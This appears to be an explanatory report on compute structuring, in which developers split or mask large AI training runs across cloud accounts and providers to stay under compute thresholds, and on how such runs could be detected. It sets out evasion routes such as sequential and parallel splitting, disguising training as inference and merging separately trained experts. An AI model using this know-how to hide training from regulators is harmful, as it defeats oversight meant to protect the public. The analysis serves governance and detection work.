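# Detecting large AI training runs split across cloud accounts and providers

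## Training compute, cloud accounts and the reasons to split a run

Compute structuring is the practice of splitting or altering computing jobs to stay outside a rule. In artificial intelligence, these rules apply to models whose training took more than a set amount of computation, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A developer could divide one large training run among several cloud accounts, regions or companies so that no single piece looks large enough for the rules to apply. Whether anyone outside the developer could notice a divided run depends on how training works, where the legal thresholds lie, and what cloud providers know about their customers.

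### What training computes

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training is the computation that sets the weights. Inference is the use of the trained model, such as to answer a question someone types.

Training proceeds in small steps over a huge body of text, which software first cuts into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the training program calculates, for every weight, how a small change would have altered the error in that prediction. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next batch. Inference needs only forward passes.

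The cost of all this is surprisingly easy to estimate. A forward pass takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2N operations for a model with N parameters. The backward pass costs about twice as much, a ratio that *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) treats as a physical constraint on anyone trying to disguise training, since the extra operations consume extra energy. That makes 4N more, and 6N in total, which is also the figure that Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use for Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Over D training tokens the total is

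C = 6ND

In 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained that version on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of large models, lists the same number.

Llama is a convenient example because Meta published both inputs to the calculation, which most leading developers keep secret, but it is not at today's frontier. Epoch AI put the largest known run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some thirteen times more than Llama's. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

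The formula covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use a second stage, reinforcement learning, to teach the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This stage also uses computation, and laws differ in how they count it.

### Why a large run needs thousands of linked chips

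An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations. NVIDIA's H100, a common one, peaks at just under 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision developers usually choose for training, and a well-run job sustains perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 3,000 years for the Llama calculation. According to Seferis and Fist, a frontier run typically lasts about 100 days. Finishing the Llama calculation in that time would take around 11,000 H100s.

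Those chips have to work together. Llama's weights alone take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so engineers have to spread even one copy of the model over a group of chips. They assign different layers to different chips or split single layers across several. Either way, the chips in the group constantly exchange intermediate results.

To speed up training, developers run many copies of the model, called replicas, at the same time on different portions of the text. A single replica may occupy a group of machines. Because each replica learns from different data, the replicas would diverge if they were not synchronised. In the standard method, the machines therefore sum the corrections from all the replicas at every step and apply the combined correction to each one, which keeps the replicas identical.

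The amount of data in each exchange is comparable to the size of the model, which is why developers put the chips in one cluster, joined by very fast links. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers, as a deliberately harsh case, a home-grade internet connection of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the connections between servers in a data centre. Sending Llama's 810 gigabytes once over such a line would take about 18 hours, while a training step inside a cluster takes seconds. For a long time, splitting a run between distant sites made it impractically slow, which spared regulators much of the work of preventing it. Low-communication training, in which replicas exchange updates rarely or in compressed form, has narrowed the gap in speed between split runs and runs in a single cluster.

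### Three thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, or of computing capacity, above which a rule applies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds as a first filter for models that may deserve attention, triggering a duty to notify the authorities and then closer scrutiny, such as model evaluations and risk assessments. Thresholds are not meant to mark the exact number of operations at which a model becomes dangerous.

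Three figures recur in the debate:

- **10^25 FLOP, in the European Union's AI Act.** A general-purpose model above this line counts as presumptively posing "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission. These duties have applied since August 2025.
- **10^26 FLOP, in California's SB 53.** The law took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers above the line to publish their safety frameworks, and it covers the reporting of serious incidents.
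- **10^26 FLOP, in US Executive Order 14110.** President Biden signed the order in October 2023, and it obliged developers to report such runs to the federal government. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, so this figure now has no legal force, though much of the research on detecting split runs took it as the model case.

The Llama run is well above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Four equal parts would each use about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. A developer would have to split a run of 10^27 FLOP into eleven parts to keep each below 10^26, and into more than a hundred to keep each below 10^25. The further a run exceeds a threshold, the more accounts the developer has to supply, pay for and keep separate, and presumably the more chances there are to make a mistake.

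Splitting a training run across accounts does not appear to change the developer's obligations, because the thresholds apply to the model and its total training compute, not to each account. It does make the run's full size harder for others to see, since only the developer has a record of the whole run.

The compute thresholds may change. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June 2026, though it called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed 10^25 cutoff on 30 November. He said it could burden smaller developers and is about a hundredth of the computation behind leading models.

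Anthropic wants the lower figure because most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026. McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress. A capable developer can therefore fall below a threshold without splitting or hiding anything. Detecting split runs doesn't close that gap, because it only helps enforce a threshold against developers whose runs exceed it.

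Few models so far have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The first that Epoch AI estimated to be above that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and by extrapolation Epoch AI expected around 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027. A monitoring scheme would therefore look for a handful of cases among a very large number of ordinary computing jobs.

### How renting works, and what the landlord can see

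Few organisations can afford a cluster of this size, so many rent one. A compute provider, or cloud provider, is a company that rents out accelerators. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, to include firms such as Meta that supply computing power mainly to themselves, so that a company cannot escape oversight by calling its own use internal. But when a developer owns its data centres, no outside provider keeps records on it, and monitoring by cloud companies covers it only if the law requires it to monitor itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which covers five of the largest frontier developers, notes that some of them rely primarily on rented capacity.

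A tenant is a customer that runs jobs on a provider's machines. The tenant opens an account, which carries a name, a means of payment and a running total of use. It also chooses a region, which is a group of data centres in one part of the world. One company can hold many accounts for ordinary reasons, such as keeping departments' budgets separate, and its subsidiaries can hold more. A reseller may also rent capacity in bulk from the provider and rent it out in smaller lots. The provider's contract is then with the reseller, and the provider may not know who the final user is.

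The provider does have good information about how much chip time a customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour, one accelerator for one hour. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that chip-hours can be converted into total operations. The Llama calculation, at the 40% rate assumed above, comes to roughly 26 million chip-hours. Multiplying those hours by the chip's peak speed gives an upper limit of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about two and a half times the true figure, because billing records don't show how much of that speed the chips reached.

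Providers also record which hardware a tenant reserved and for how long, and they collect routine measurements such as energy use and network traffic volume. They do not normally look at the tenant's code or data. Heim and colleagues think the available measurements are probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference, but they say providers cannot learn finer details, such as which data went into a model, without access to the customer's files.

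Suppose a developer splits the Llama run evenly across four providers. Each provider then has a customer renting about 2,750 accelerators for 100 days. That customer is large, but its total compute stays under 10^25 FLOP, and it sends some data to internet addresses outside the provider's network, as most customers do. The provider's own records therefore don't show that a frontier model is being trained. If one company held all four accounts, it could compare its records for them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) observes that detection across companies will be difficult unless the providers share information. Competitors do not ordinarily show each other their customer lists.

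### The word "structuring"

The term "structuring" comes from banking. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. Someone who splits $27,000 in cash into three deposits of $9,000, perhaps at three different banks, to avoid that report is structuring, which is a federal offence even when the money was earned legally. Egan and Heim applied the word to computing in 2023, out of concern that one entity might pose as several customers. Seferis and Fist draw the same comparison at greater length.

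Seferis and Fist distinguish two ways of dividing a run. A developer can work sequentially, training for a while on one account, then moving the half-trained weights to another and continuing there. They regard this as the most straightforward and economical option, because the logistics change but the technical work hardly does. The developer can also work in parallel, using low-communication methods to train replicas on several accounts at once and synchronise them from time to time. Seferis and Fist also count masking, or making a training job resemble something else such as inference or a weather simulation, as a form of structuring.

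The banking comparison fits the institutions well. Both cases involve a reporting threshold and several firms that each hold part of the picture, and the obvious remedy is to make those firms identify their customers. Detecting a split training run is harder in one respect, because a bank teller can count a $9,000 cash deposit, but a block of chip-hours might be training, inference or an atmospheric simulation. It is easier in another, because the parts of a training run, unlike deposits already in the bank, must keep exchanging weights or updates to produce a single model, and an investigator can look for that traffic.

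*Distributed and Decentralised Training* judges that the new methods make parallel structuring significantly more feasible than before, but says it is unclear how likely anyone is to attempt it. A developer might split a run to avoid the cost and delay of evaluations or to keep a project secret from competitors. A buyer subject to export controls might do so to hide its identity. There are also innocent reasons to use several sites. A single site may not have enough free chips, or another may be cheaper. Seferis and Fist define structuring as requiring an intention to avoid regulation, so splitting a run is not by itself structuring.

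### What a detector must establish

A provider or regulator trying to find a structured run has to establish three things.

Detecting a split run requires establishing three things. The first is that a given job is training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* treats this as the foundation, because if tenants can disguise training as another workload, there is no identified training compute to add up and the defence against structuring fails. The second is who controls the job, which means identifying the person or company ultimately behind the account, not just the name on it. The third is which other jobs, on other accounts and with other providers, belong to the same run.

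Answers to the last two questions can partly substitute for each other. Regular transfers of weights between two clusters would link the jobs even if both tenants had given false names. Proof that one company controls both accounts would justify asking what they are for, but it would not show that the jobs belong to one run, because a large developer has many training jobs going at any time and most of them are separate experiments. Adding up all of a company's jobs would put many innocent companies over the compute threshold.

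## What counts as one training run

The total for a training run should therefore include every job that contributed to a single model, not all of a company's computing. But laws disagree about where one model ends and the next begins. Compute structuring is also hard to identify because its definition depends partly on why a developer divided the work, which a provider can't determine from power readings or bills.

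### Three forms of structuring

Seferis and Fist define compute structuring as a technique in which developers "split or modify compute workloads for the purpose of avoiding regulation". A workload is a computing job as the provider sees it. The definition requires both the act of splitting or modifying a job, which may leave traces in a provider's records, and the developer's intent to avoid regulation. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, and the definition covers any rule a developer might want to escape, not just compute thresholds.

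In the sequential form, each account trains the model partway and passes the weights to the next. If the Llama run were split this way over four accounts, each account would use the full number of chips, roughly 11,000, for 25 days, and the weights would change accounts only three times.

In the parallel form, the four accounts train replicas and exchange updates throughout the 100 days, but each needs only a quarter of the chips. Each account pays for about 6.6 million chip-hours in either form, so the total on the bill doesn't distinguish the two, although the number of chips and the dates do.

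Masking, or presenting training as other work, doesn't reduce the amount of computation and can leave the run in one piece. If masking works, the job isn't counted as training at all, whereas the two kinds of splitting keep anyone from adding the parts together. A developer could also combine masking with either kind of splitting.

### Distributed, decentralised and structured runs

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan separate two ideas that policy writers often conflate. Distributed training uses physically distant pools of chips under one coordinating organisation. Decentralised training uses chips contributed by members of a community, without a central coordinator. Kryś, Sharma and Egan classify known models by how many parties supply the chips and how many sites hold them. xAI trained Grok 3 as a single party at one site, while OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 as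 a single party at several sites. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 used chips from many contributors in many places. They found no example of several parties bringing chips to one site.

Most training networks classed as decentralised still have a centre, either a server that all the updates pass through or an organisation that assigns work to the machines and tracks them. According to Kryś, Sharma and Egan, no training protocol had become fully decentralised as of mid-2025.

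Structuring doesn't fit fully into either category. A parallel structured run is usually distributed training in which one party looks like several. A sequential one may not be distributed. For example, the four Llama jobs could run one after another in the same building, on the same chips, under four account names. A monitoring scheme designed to detect only training between distant sites would miss such a run.

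Several lawful practices resemble structuring from the outside. One is spreading a run across several sites because no single site has enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* puts the largest runs of its time at well above 100 megawatts, enough for around 80,000 households, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much, and developers combined several data centres for both GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. This can be technically the same as parallel structuring, with replicas at different sites and updates passing between them, but the developer isn't trying to keep the run below a threshold and counts all of it when a rule requires the total.

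Volunteer training looks even more suspicious, because the accounts belong to different people. The INTELLECT-1 machines sat on different continents and synchronised about every 38 minutes, but the organisers had no compute threshold to avoid. The model has about 10 billion parameters, and even if they had trained it on as much text as Llama, the formula C = 6ND gives less than 10^24 FLOP, under a tenth of the European threshold. A much larger volunteer run could cross that threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually hold the coordinator of such a collaboration responsible, or possibly the collaboration itself, depending on the case. If a network had no coordinator, the Commission would have no obvious party to contact.

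A foreign firm may also rent chips abroad, openly and in its own name, perhaps because it can't get enough at home. Whether or not export rules allow the rental, this isn't structuring, because the firm hasn't split or disguised anything. It would become structuring if the firm divided the work among several accounts to keep export authorities from noticing.

### The unit that a rule counts

Whether splitting a training run helps a developer avoid a rule depends on what the rule measures. Existing and past rules use several different units, and cloud providers' records use another.

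| Unit | Where it appears | What dividing a run changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | EU AI Act (10^25 FLOP) and SB 53 (10^26 FLOP) | Nothing in principle, since the parts still add up |
| Developer | Revenue test in SB 53 and in New York's RAISE Act | Nothing, provided the law reaches affiliated companies |
| Cluster | Executive Order 14110, now rescinded (10^20 operations per second) | Each cluster may fall below the line |
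| Data centre | The same order, which counted only machines in a single data centre | Each site counts separately |
| Customer | A provider's records of chip use | Each account looks smaller unless someone links them |

The order's cluster threshold corresponded to roughly 100,000 H100s. A limit on capacity is easy to apply because an official can check it before training starts, without knowing what the chips are for. But it depends only on what a machine could do, so it would cover a large weather-forecasting centre and miss a long training run on a smaller cluster.

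Rules about developers can set thresholds based on a company's total spending or revenue. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. A developer would gain little by passing off one run as several models, because the spending would still count toward the total. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, replaces this test with California's, which is annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates.

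The customer is the only unit a cloud provider can count from its own billing records. Heim and colleagues discuss this kind of accounting and note as a weakness that a given number of chips could be used for one large run, several small ones, or serving a finished model.

### How the EU and California add up a model

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used to train a model. In its non-binding guidelines, the European Commission explains that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run. Anything the developer does to the model afterwards, or has someone else do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. The four consecutive Llama jobs therefore count as one model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, whatever names are on the accounts.

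The Commission generally counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and generating artificial training text that the developer keeps private, even if some of that text is discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. When a developer merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts from existing weights, the computation used to produce those weights also counts. The Commission excludes computation used for safety testing, exploratory experiments that only informed the researchers, generating publicly accessible artificial text, and training separate models that score the main model's answers.

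It also leaves out the training of the "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains a new model on the outputs of the parent, which is usually larger. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that any standard which ignores the parent will have limited effect, because a developer can use most of the compute on the parent and report only the small amount used to train its successor. They credited the Commission's draft with counting parent models, but the final text lists them among its exclusions.

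A developer may estimate its total in either of two ways. It can count operations from the model's design, as in C = 6ND, or it can use the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (not parameters, as in the other formula), L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, and U is the share of that speed the job achieved. A provider knows the first three from its own records but has to guess the fourth. Even the developer's compute estimate need only be accurate to within 30%, so if a developer honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true value could be nearly 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold.

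The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by stopping pretraining early and calling the rest refinement. The law also covers a developer that has started a run and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, so it can treat two unfinished runs of the same size differently depending on how their developers plan to continue.

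Most of the law's duties apply only if the developer both reaches the compute threshold and passes the revenue test (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The law adds affiliates' revenue together but has no similar provision for their computation. This leaves some room for argument about a group of companies that trains a model in stages, each under a different subsidiary.

### Hard cases

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a second company downloads them and trains for another 2 × 10^24. The resulting model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is over the European threshold, but it's hard to say who owes the notification. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The second company used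 less than a third, which would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the first company's own training was below the European threshold.

If the first company had instead hired the second to do the same work, the guidelines would treat all of it as one model, and the first company would have to notify the Commission. The chips, data and final weights could be identical in both cases. The difference is an agreement between the companies, which a cloud provider has no obvious way to see.

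SB 53 has a similar gap, at larger amounts of compute. Its definition of a frontier model seems to include the original training run even when someone else carried it out, but its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". A company that added 2 × 10^25 FLOP to another's 9 × 10^25 might therefore have a frontier model without being a frontier developer. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with this case directly. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model once it took 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis.

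Casper and colleagues would generally leave open models out of the compute total because anyone can start from them for free. But they recognize that a developer could exploit this by publishing a half-trained model and then continuing to train it without counting the earlier compute. They suggest that regulators still count a developer's own recent releases, such as those from the six months before the new project began, and treat formal partners as a single developer. The partner rule would cover companies with a written contract but miss those with only an informal understanding.

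A mixture-of-experts model contains several sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Developers normally train the experts together, but Sukhbaatar and colleagues showed in 2024 that developers can instead copy a starting model, train the copies separately on different data, and combine them at the end with some fine-tuning. Seferis and Fist identify this as the case that could defeat their detection method, because the separate jobs exchange almost no data. They add that nobody had shown it to work at the scale of frontier models.

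If the starting model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP and each of four copies took another 2.5 × 10^24, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25, not counting the final fine-tuning. Before the merger, each of the four models stands at only 4.5 × 10^24. A developer that planned the merger from the start knows that the merged model will cross the European threshold and must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing, while one that first thinks of merging the models a year later has no duty to notify until then. A provider watching the four jobs could not tell these developers apart during training.

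In reinforcement learning, the size of a run also depends on whether the total includes generating text as well as training on it. The model generates many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations, a third of the 6N needed to train on one. If a developer generates ten attempts of similar length for every one it trains on, generation takes 20N operations for every 6N of training. Leaving generation out would therefore shrink the total from 26N to 6N, a factor of about four.

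The European Commission doesn't mention this kind of generation by name, but its general rule and its treatment of private artificial text both suggest that generation counts. SB 53 lists reinforcement learning without separating the two activities, which also suggests that it counts. To a provider, however, the generating machines are doing inference. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that this later stage of training suits sites with limited communication, so a developer might well put generation elsewhere for ordinary engineering reasons. A provider that sorted jobs into training and inference and added up only the training would undercount the run, even if the developer hid nothing.

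The opposite mistake is to add together training runs that are separate. Imagine a university whose fifty research groups hold fifty accounts with one provider, and each group trains its own model with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Together they use 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, so a count by customer would flag the university. A law that counts by model would not, because each model uses only a fortieth of the threshold. The New York legislature evidently foresaw a similar problem when it wrote its aggregate spending test. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the act at that stage excluded universities engaged in academic research.

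If the fifty groups were instead training one model together, their bills could look the same. The difference would be that weights or updates passed between the accounts, which is at least a physical fact that somebody could check.

### Looking for totals instead of motives

Someone with full access to the files could settle the reinforcement learning and university cases by arithmetic, without knowing anyone's intentions. The case of the continued open model depends on the relationship between two companies, and the case of the merged experts depends, until the merger, on the developer's plan. Neither the relationship nor the plan is quite the motive in the definition of structuring, because two companies may cooperate, and a developer may plan a merger, without intending to avoid a rule.

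The duty to notify doesn't depend on why a developer split a run, so motive matters less to a detector than the definition suggests. A developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP using ten sites because it lacks electricity must notify the European Commission, just like one that used ten accounts to hide. A regulator can leave motive aside at first and ask whether a set of jobs adds up to a model above the threshold, and whether anyone has reported that model. It would find notifications on file for most of the large multi-site runs. Cloud providers don't hold those files, so they would have to pass their findings to someone who does.

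An unreported total above the limit is still weak evidence of evasion. The developer may have made an honest estimate that fell below the limit, or the jobs may have been separate all along. The algorithm that Seferis and Fist propose adds up a customer's consecutive jobs if they might be training, without checking that one passed its weights to the next, so a laboratory that ran a year of unrelated experiments could exceed the limit. They accept such false alarms because the algorithm only refers a customer for inspection, and the inspectors can then ask for records that show which weights went where.

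## How far a training run can be spread across sites

A developer that splits a run sequentially moves the weights only a few times, so almost any connection will do. Splitting it in parallel is harder, because the replicas on separate accounts must keep exchanging updates. The size and frequency of those exchanges limit how far apart the machines can be and how many pieces the run can have. The number of pieces matters to a developer trying to keep every piece below a threshold.

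### Why ordinary training needs fast links

A replica's gradient is the set of corrections it calculates in one training step. In ordinary training, known as data-parallel training, each replica must wait for the combined gradient of all replicas before it can start its next step.

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated how much bandwidth training across sites requires. For the largest Llama model, they assumed that each training step takes 26 seconds. With a link of about 127 gigabits (billion bits) per second between sites, the chips would spend half their time computing and half waiting. Computing 95% of the time would require about 324 gigabits per second.

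Home connections are far slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that ordinary training of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

A developer could try taking fewer, larger steps, but the returns diminish sharply beyond a certain amount of text per step, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* Adding chips makes the communication problem worse because more data has to move every second, as Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* points out.

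### Training alone, then averaging

Alternatively, each replica can take many steps between exchanges. Stich (2018) analysed a simple version, local SGD, in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*. Each machine adjusts its own copy of the weights batch by batch, as in ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and the machines average their weights only occasionally.

Stich proved that machines that exchange results only occasionally can make as much progress per calculation as machines that exchange them constantly. Over T steps, the number of exchanges can fall by a factor of up to √T, so a run of 10,000 steps could need only a hundredth as many. The proof covers only convex problems, in which the error forms a single valley. Training a language model is not a convex problem, so researchers had to test whether the method would work there.

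Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, made it work. DiLoCo stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, and the Google DeepMind team built it for "islands" of chips with poor connections between them. One round goes like this:

1. All the replicas start from the same weights, θ_old.
2. Each replica m trains alone for H steps on its own share of the text, using a standard method called the inner optimiser. It ends with weights θ_m.
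3. Each replica calculates how far it has moved, Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m, and the replicas average these changes to get Δ.
4. An outer optimiser applies Δ to θ_old, and every replica starts the next round from the result.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two replicas, training separately, lower it to 0.90 and 0.80. The average decrease is 0.15, so local SGD would set the weight to 0.85. DiLoCo treats the 0.15 as a gradient and adds momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. If those rounds also lowered the weight, it falls further than it would have without momentum. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a later Google paper, this outer step gives much better models than plain averaging.

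With eight replicas, Douillard and colleagues matched the performance of fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less. For a model the size of Llama, the simulation by Charles and colleagues shows how the required link shrinks as H grows:

| Steps between exchanges (H) | Link needed to compute 50% of the time | Link needed to compute 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 127 Gbit/s | 324 Gbit/s |
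| 10 | 19 Gbit/s | 184 Gbit/s |
| 100 | 2 Gbit/s | 34 Gbit/s |
| 300 | 0.7 Gbit/s | 13 Gbit/s |

If the replicas exchange data every 100 steps (H = 100) and each step takes 26 seconds, they would do so about every 43 minutes. They stop and wait during each exchange, so the developer still needs a fairly fast link to avoid wasting much chip time.

### Smaller messages and less waiting

DiLoCo reduces the total data sent but not the size of each exchange, since every replica still sends the whole model at once. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and sent the fragments at different times. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, one is sent at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. The replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result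 when it arrives. The team also rounded the numbers from 32 bits to 4 before sending them.

The combination was tested on a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens of text. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes between sites and the streaming version about 11, a 400-fold reduction. Both models reached the same loss, a measure of prediction error on text the model has not seen. With a link of 1 gigabit per second, ordinary training would have taken 1,097 hours and the streaming version less than nine. With an infinitely fast link, training would still have taken 6.75 hours.

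Larger models don't need proportionally faster links, because the computation in each step grows faster than the amount of data to send. In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, ordinary training needed 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second, respectively, to spend 95% of the time computing. The streaming version needed between 1 and 5 gigabits per second at all three sizes.

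The parts of the method seem to depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports an attempt to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters using only the overlap between training and communication, without the fragments. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and after about 500 with another. A developer trying to reproduce the method's results would therefore need some skill and might fail several times first.

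Streaming DiLoCo also keeps the replicas in lockstep, so one slow or broken site holds up all the others. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a Google team led by Arthur Douillard, Keith Rush, Yani Donchev and Zachary Charles removed this dependence. Each site trains continuously and sends fragments to a central program, the syncer. The syncer waits for a minimum number of sites, gives the others a short grace period, and then merges the fragments it has received, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. A failed site can catch up and rejoin later.

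The grace period was important. The team trained a model with 2 billion parameters on two generations of Google's chips, which ran at different speeds. When the syncer waited for only one site, with no grace period, the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the grace period, the score was 37.0 and no site was idle.

In tests of decoupled training, models with up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinarily trained ones. The most striking reliability figures come from simulations of millions of chips, since the real runs used only thousands. If 1.2 million chips each failed once a year on average, training across eight decoupled sites would keep 88% of the available time productive, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can drop failed machines and continue.

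The published test closest to a run split across cloud regions is also Google's. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion parameters across four separate US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing internet connections between data centres can more or less supply that bandwidth, and the run was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation. However, Google controlled all four regions, and the model was about a thirtieth the size of Llama.

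The main consequence for detection is that the pieces of a run no longer have to look alike. They can start at different times, use different chips and run at different speeds, so a provider can't rely on finding several accounts with matching jobs. But the pieces still have to exchange fragments with the syncer.

### What fewer exchanges cost as models grow

Infrequent exchanges between sites would be of little use to a developer if they made models much worse. Charles and colleagues measured the effect by training models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, both in the ordinary way and with DiLoCo. The DiLoCo runs used one, two, four or eight replicas, usually with 30 steps between exchanges. They searched for the best settings in each case, used the trends to predict good settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, and then trained those too. Every model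 in the main comparison was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the most from a given amount of computation.

The table shows how much higher (worse) or lower the loss was than with ordinary training.

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
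| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not reported |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

Using more replicas makes the model worse, but the effect is smaller for larger models. Charles and colleagues tried gaps of up to 300 steps between exchanges and found that lengthening the gap also raised the loss less in larger models.

Loss falls so slowly with extra computation that even these small percentages correspond to noticeable amounts of compute. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, making up a 1.1% difference takes about 25% more compute, and making up 0.3% takes about 6%. The extra operations also count toward a legal threshold. If training with four replicas still needed 6% more compute at Llama's size, matching the original model would take about 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, or almost exactly 10^25 for each of the four parts, whereas an equal split of the original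 total put each part just below 10^25.

There are two reasons to be careful with the trend. With four replicas, the penalty rose from 0.18% at 4 billion parameters to 0.29% at 10 billion, so the improvement didn't continue at the largest size tested. That could be noise, or the predicted settings may have been a little off. The comparison with ordinary training also understates the penalty from splitting, because DiLoCo with a single replica beat ordinary training at every size. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the outer optimiser, which a developer with one cluster could also use. Compared with single-replica DiLoCo, eight replicas raised loss by about 1.5% at 2.4 billion parameters.

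Epoch AI estimates from the same data that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to compensate. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster. Epoch AI calls that extrapolation naive, and 10,000 replicas is more than a thousand times the largest number that Charles and colleagues tested.

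### Public runs over the internet

Several groups have used these methods to train models on chips contributed by different parties. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The run used DiLoCo, exchanging updates as 8-bit numbers every 100 steps. At its peak, 14 participants supplied a total of 112 H100s. Each exchange took about 8 minutes, so the chips spent about 82% of their time computing.

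*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run, completed by March 2026. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula C = 6ND. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run, whereas INTELLECT-1 admitted only approved participants.

| Run | Who could contribute | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
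|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Psyche Consilience (first run) | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
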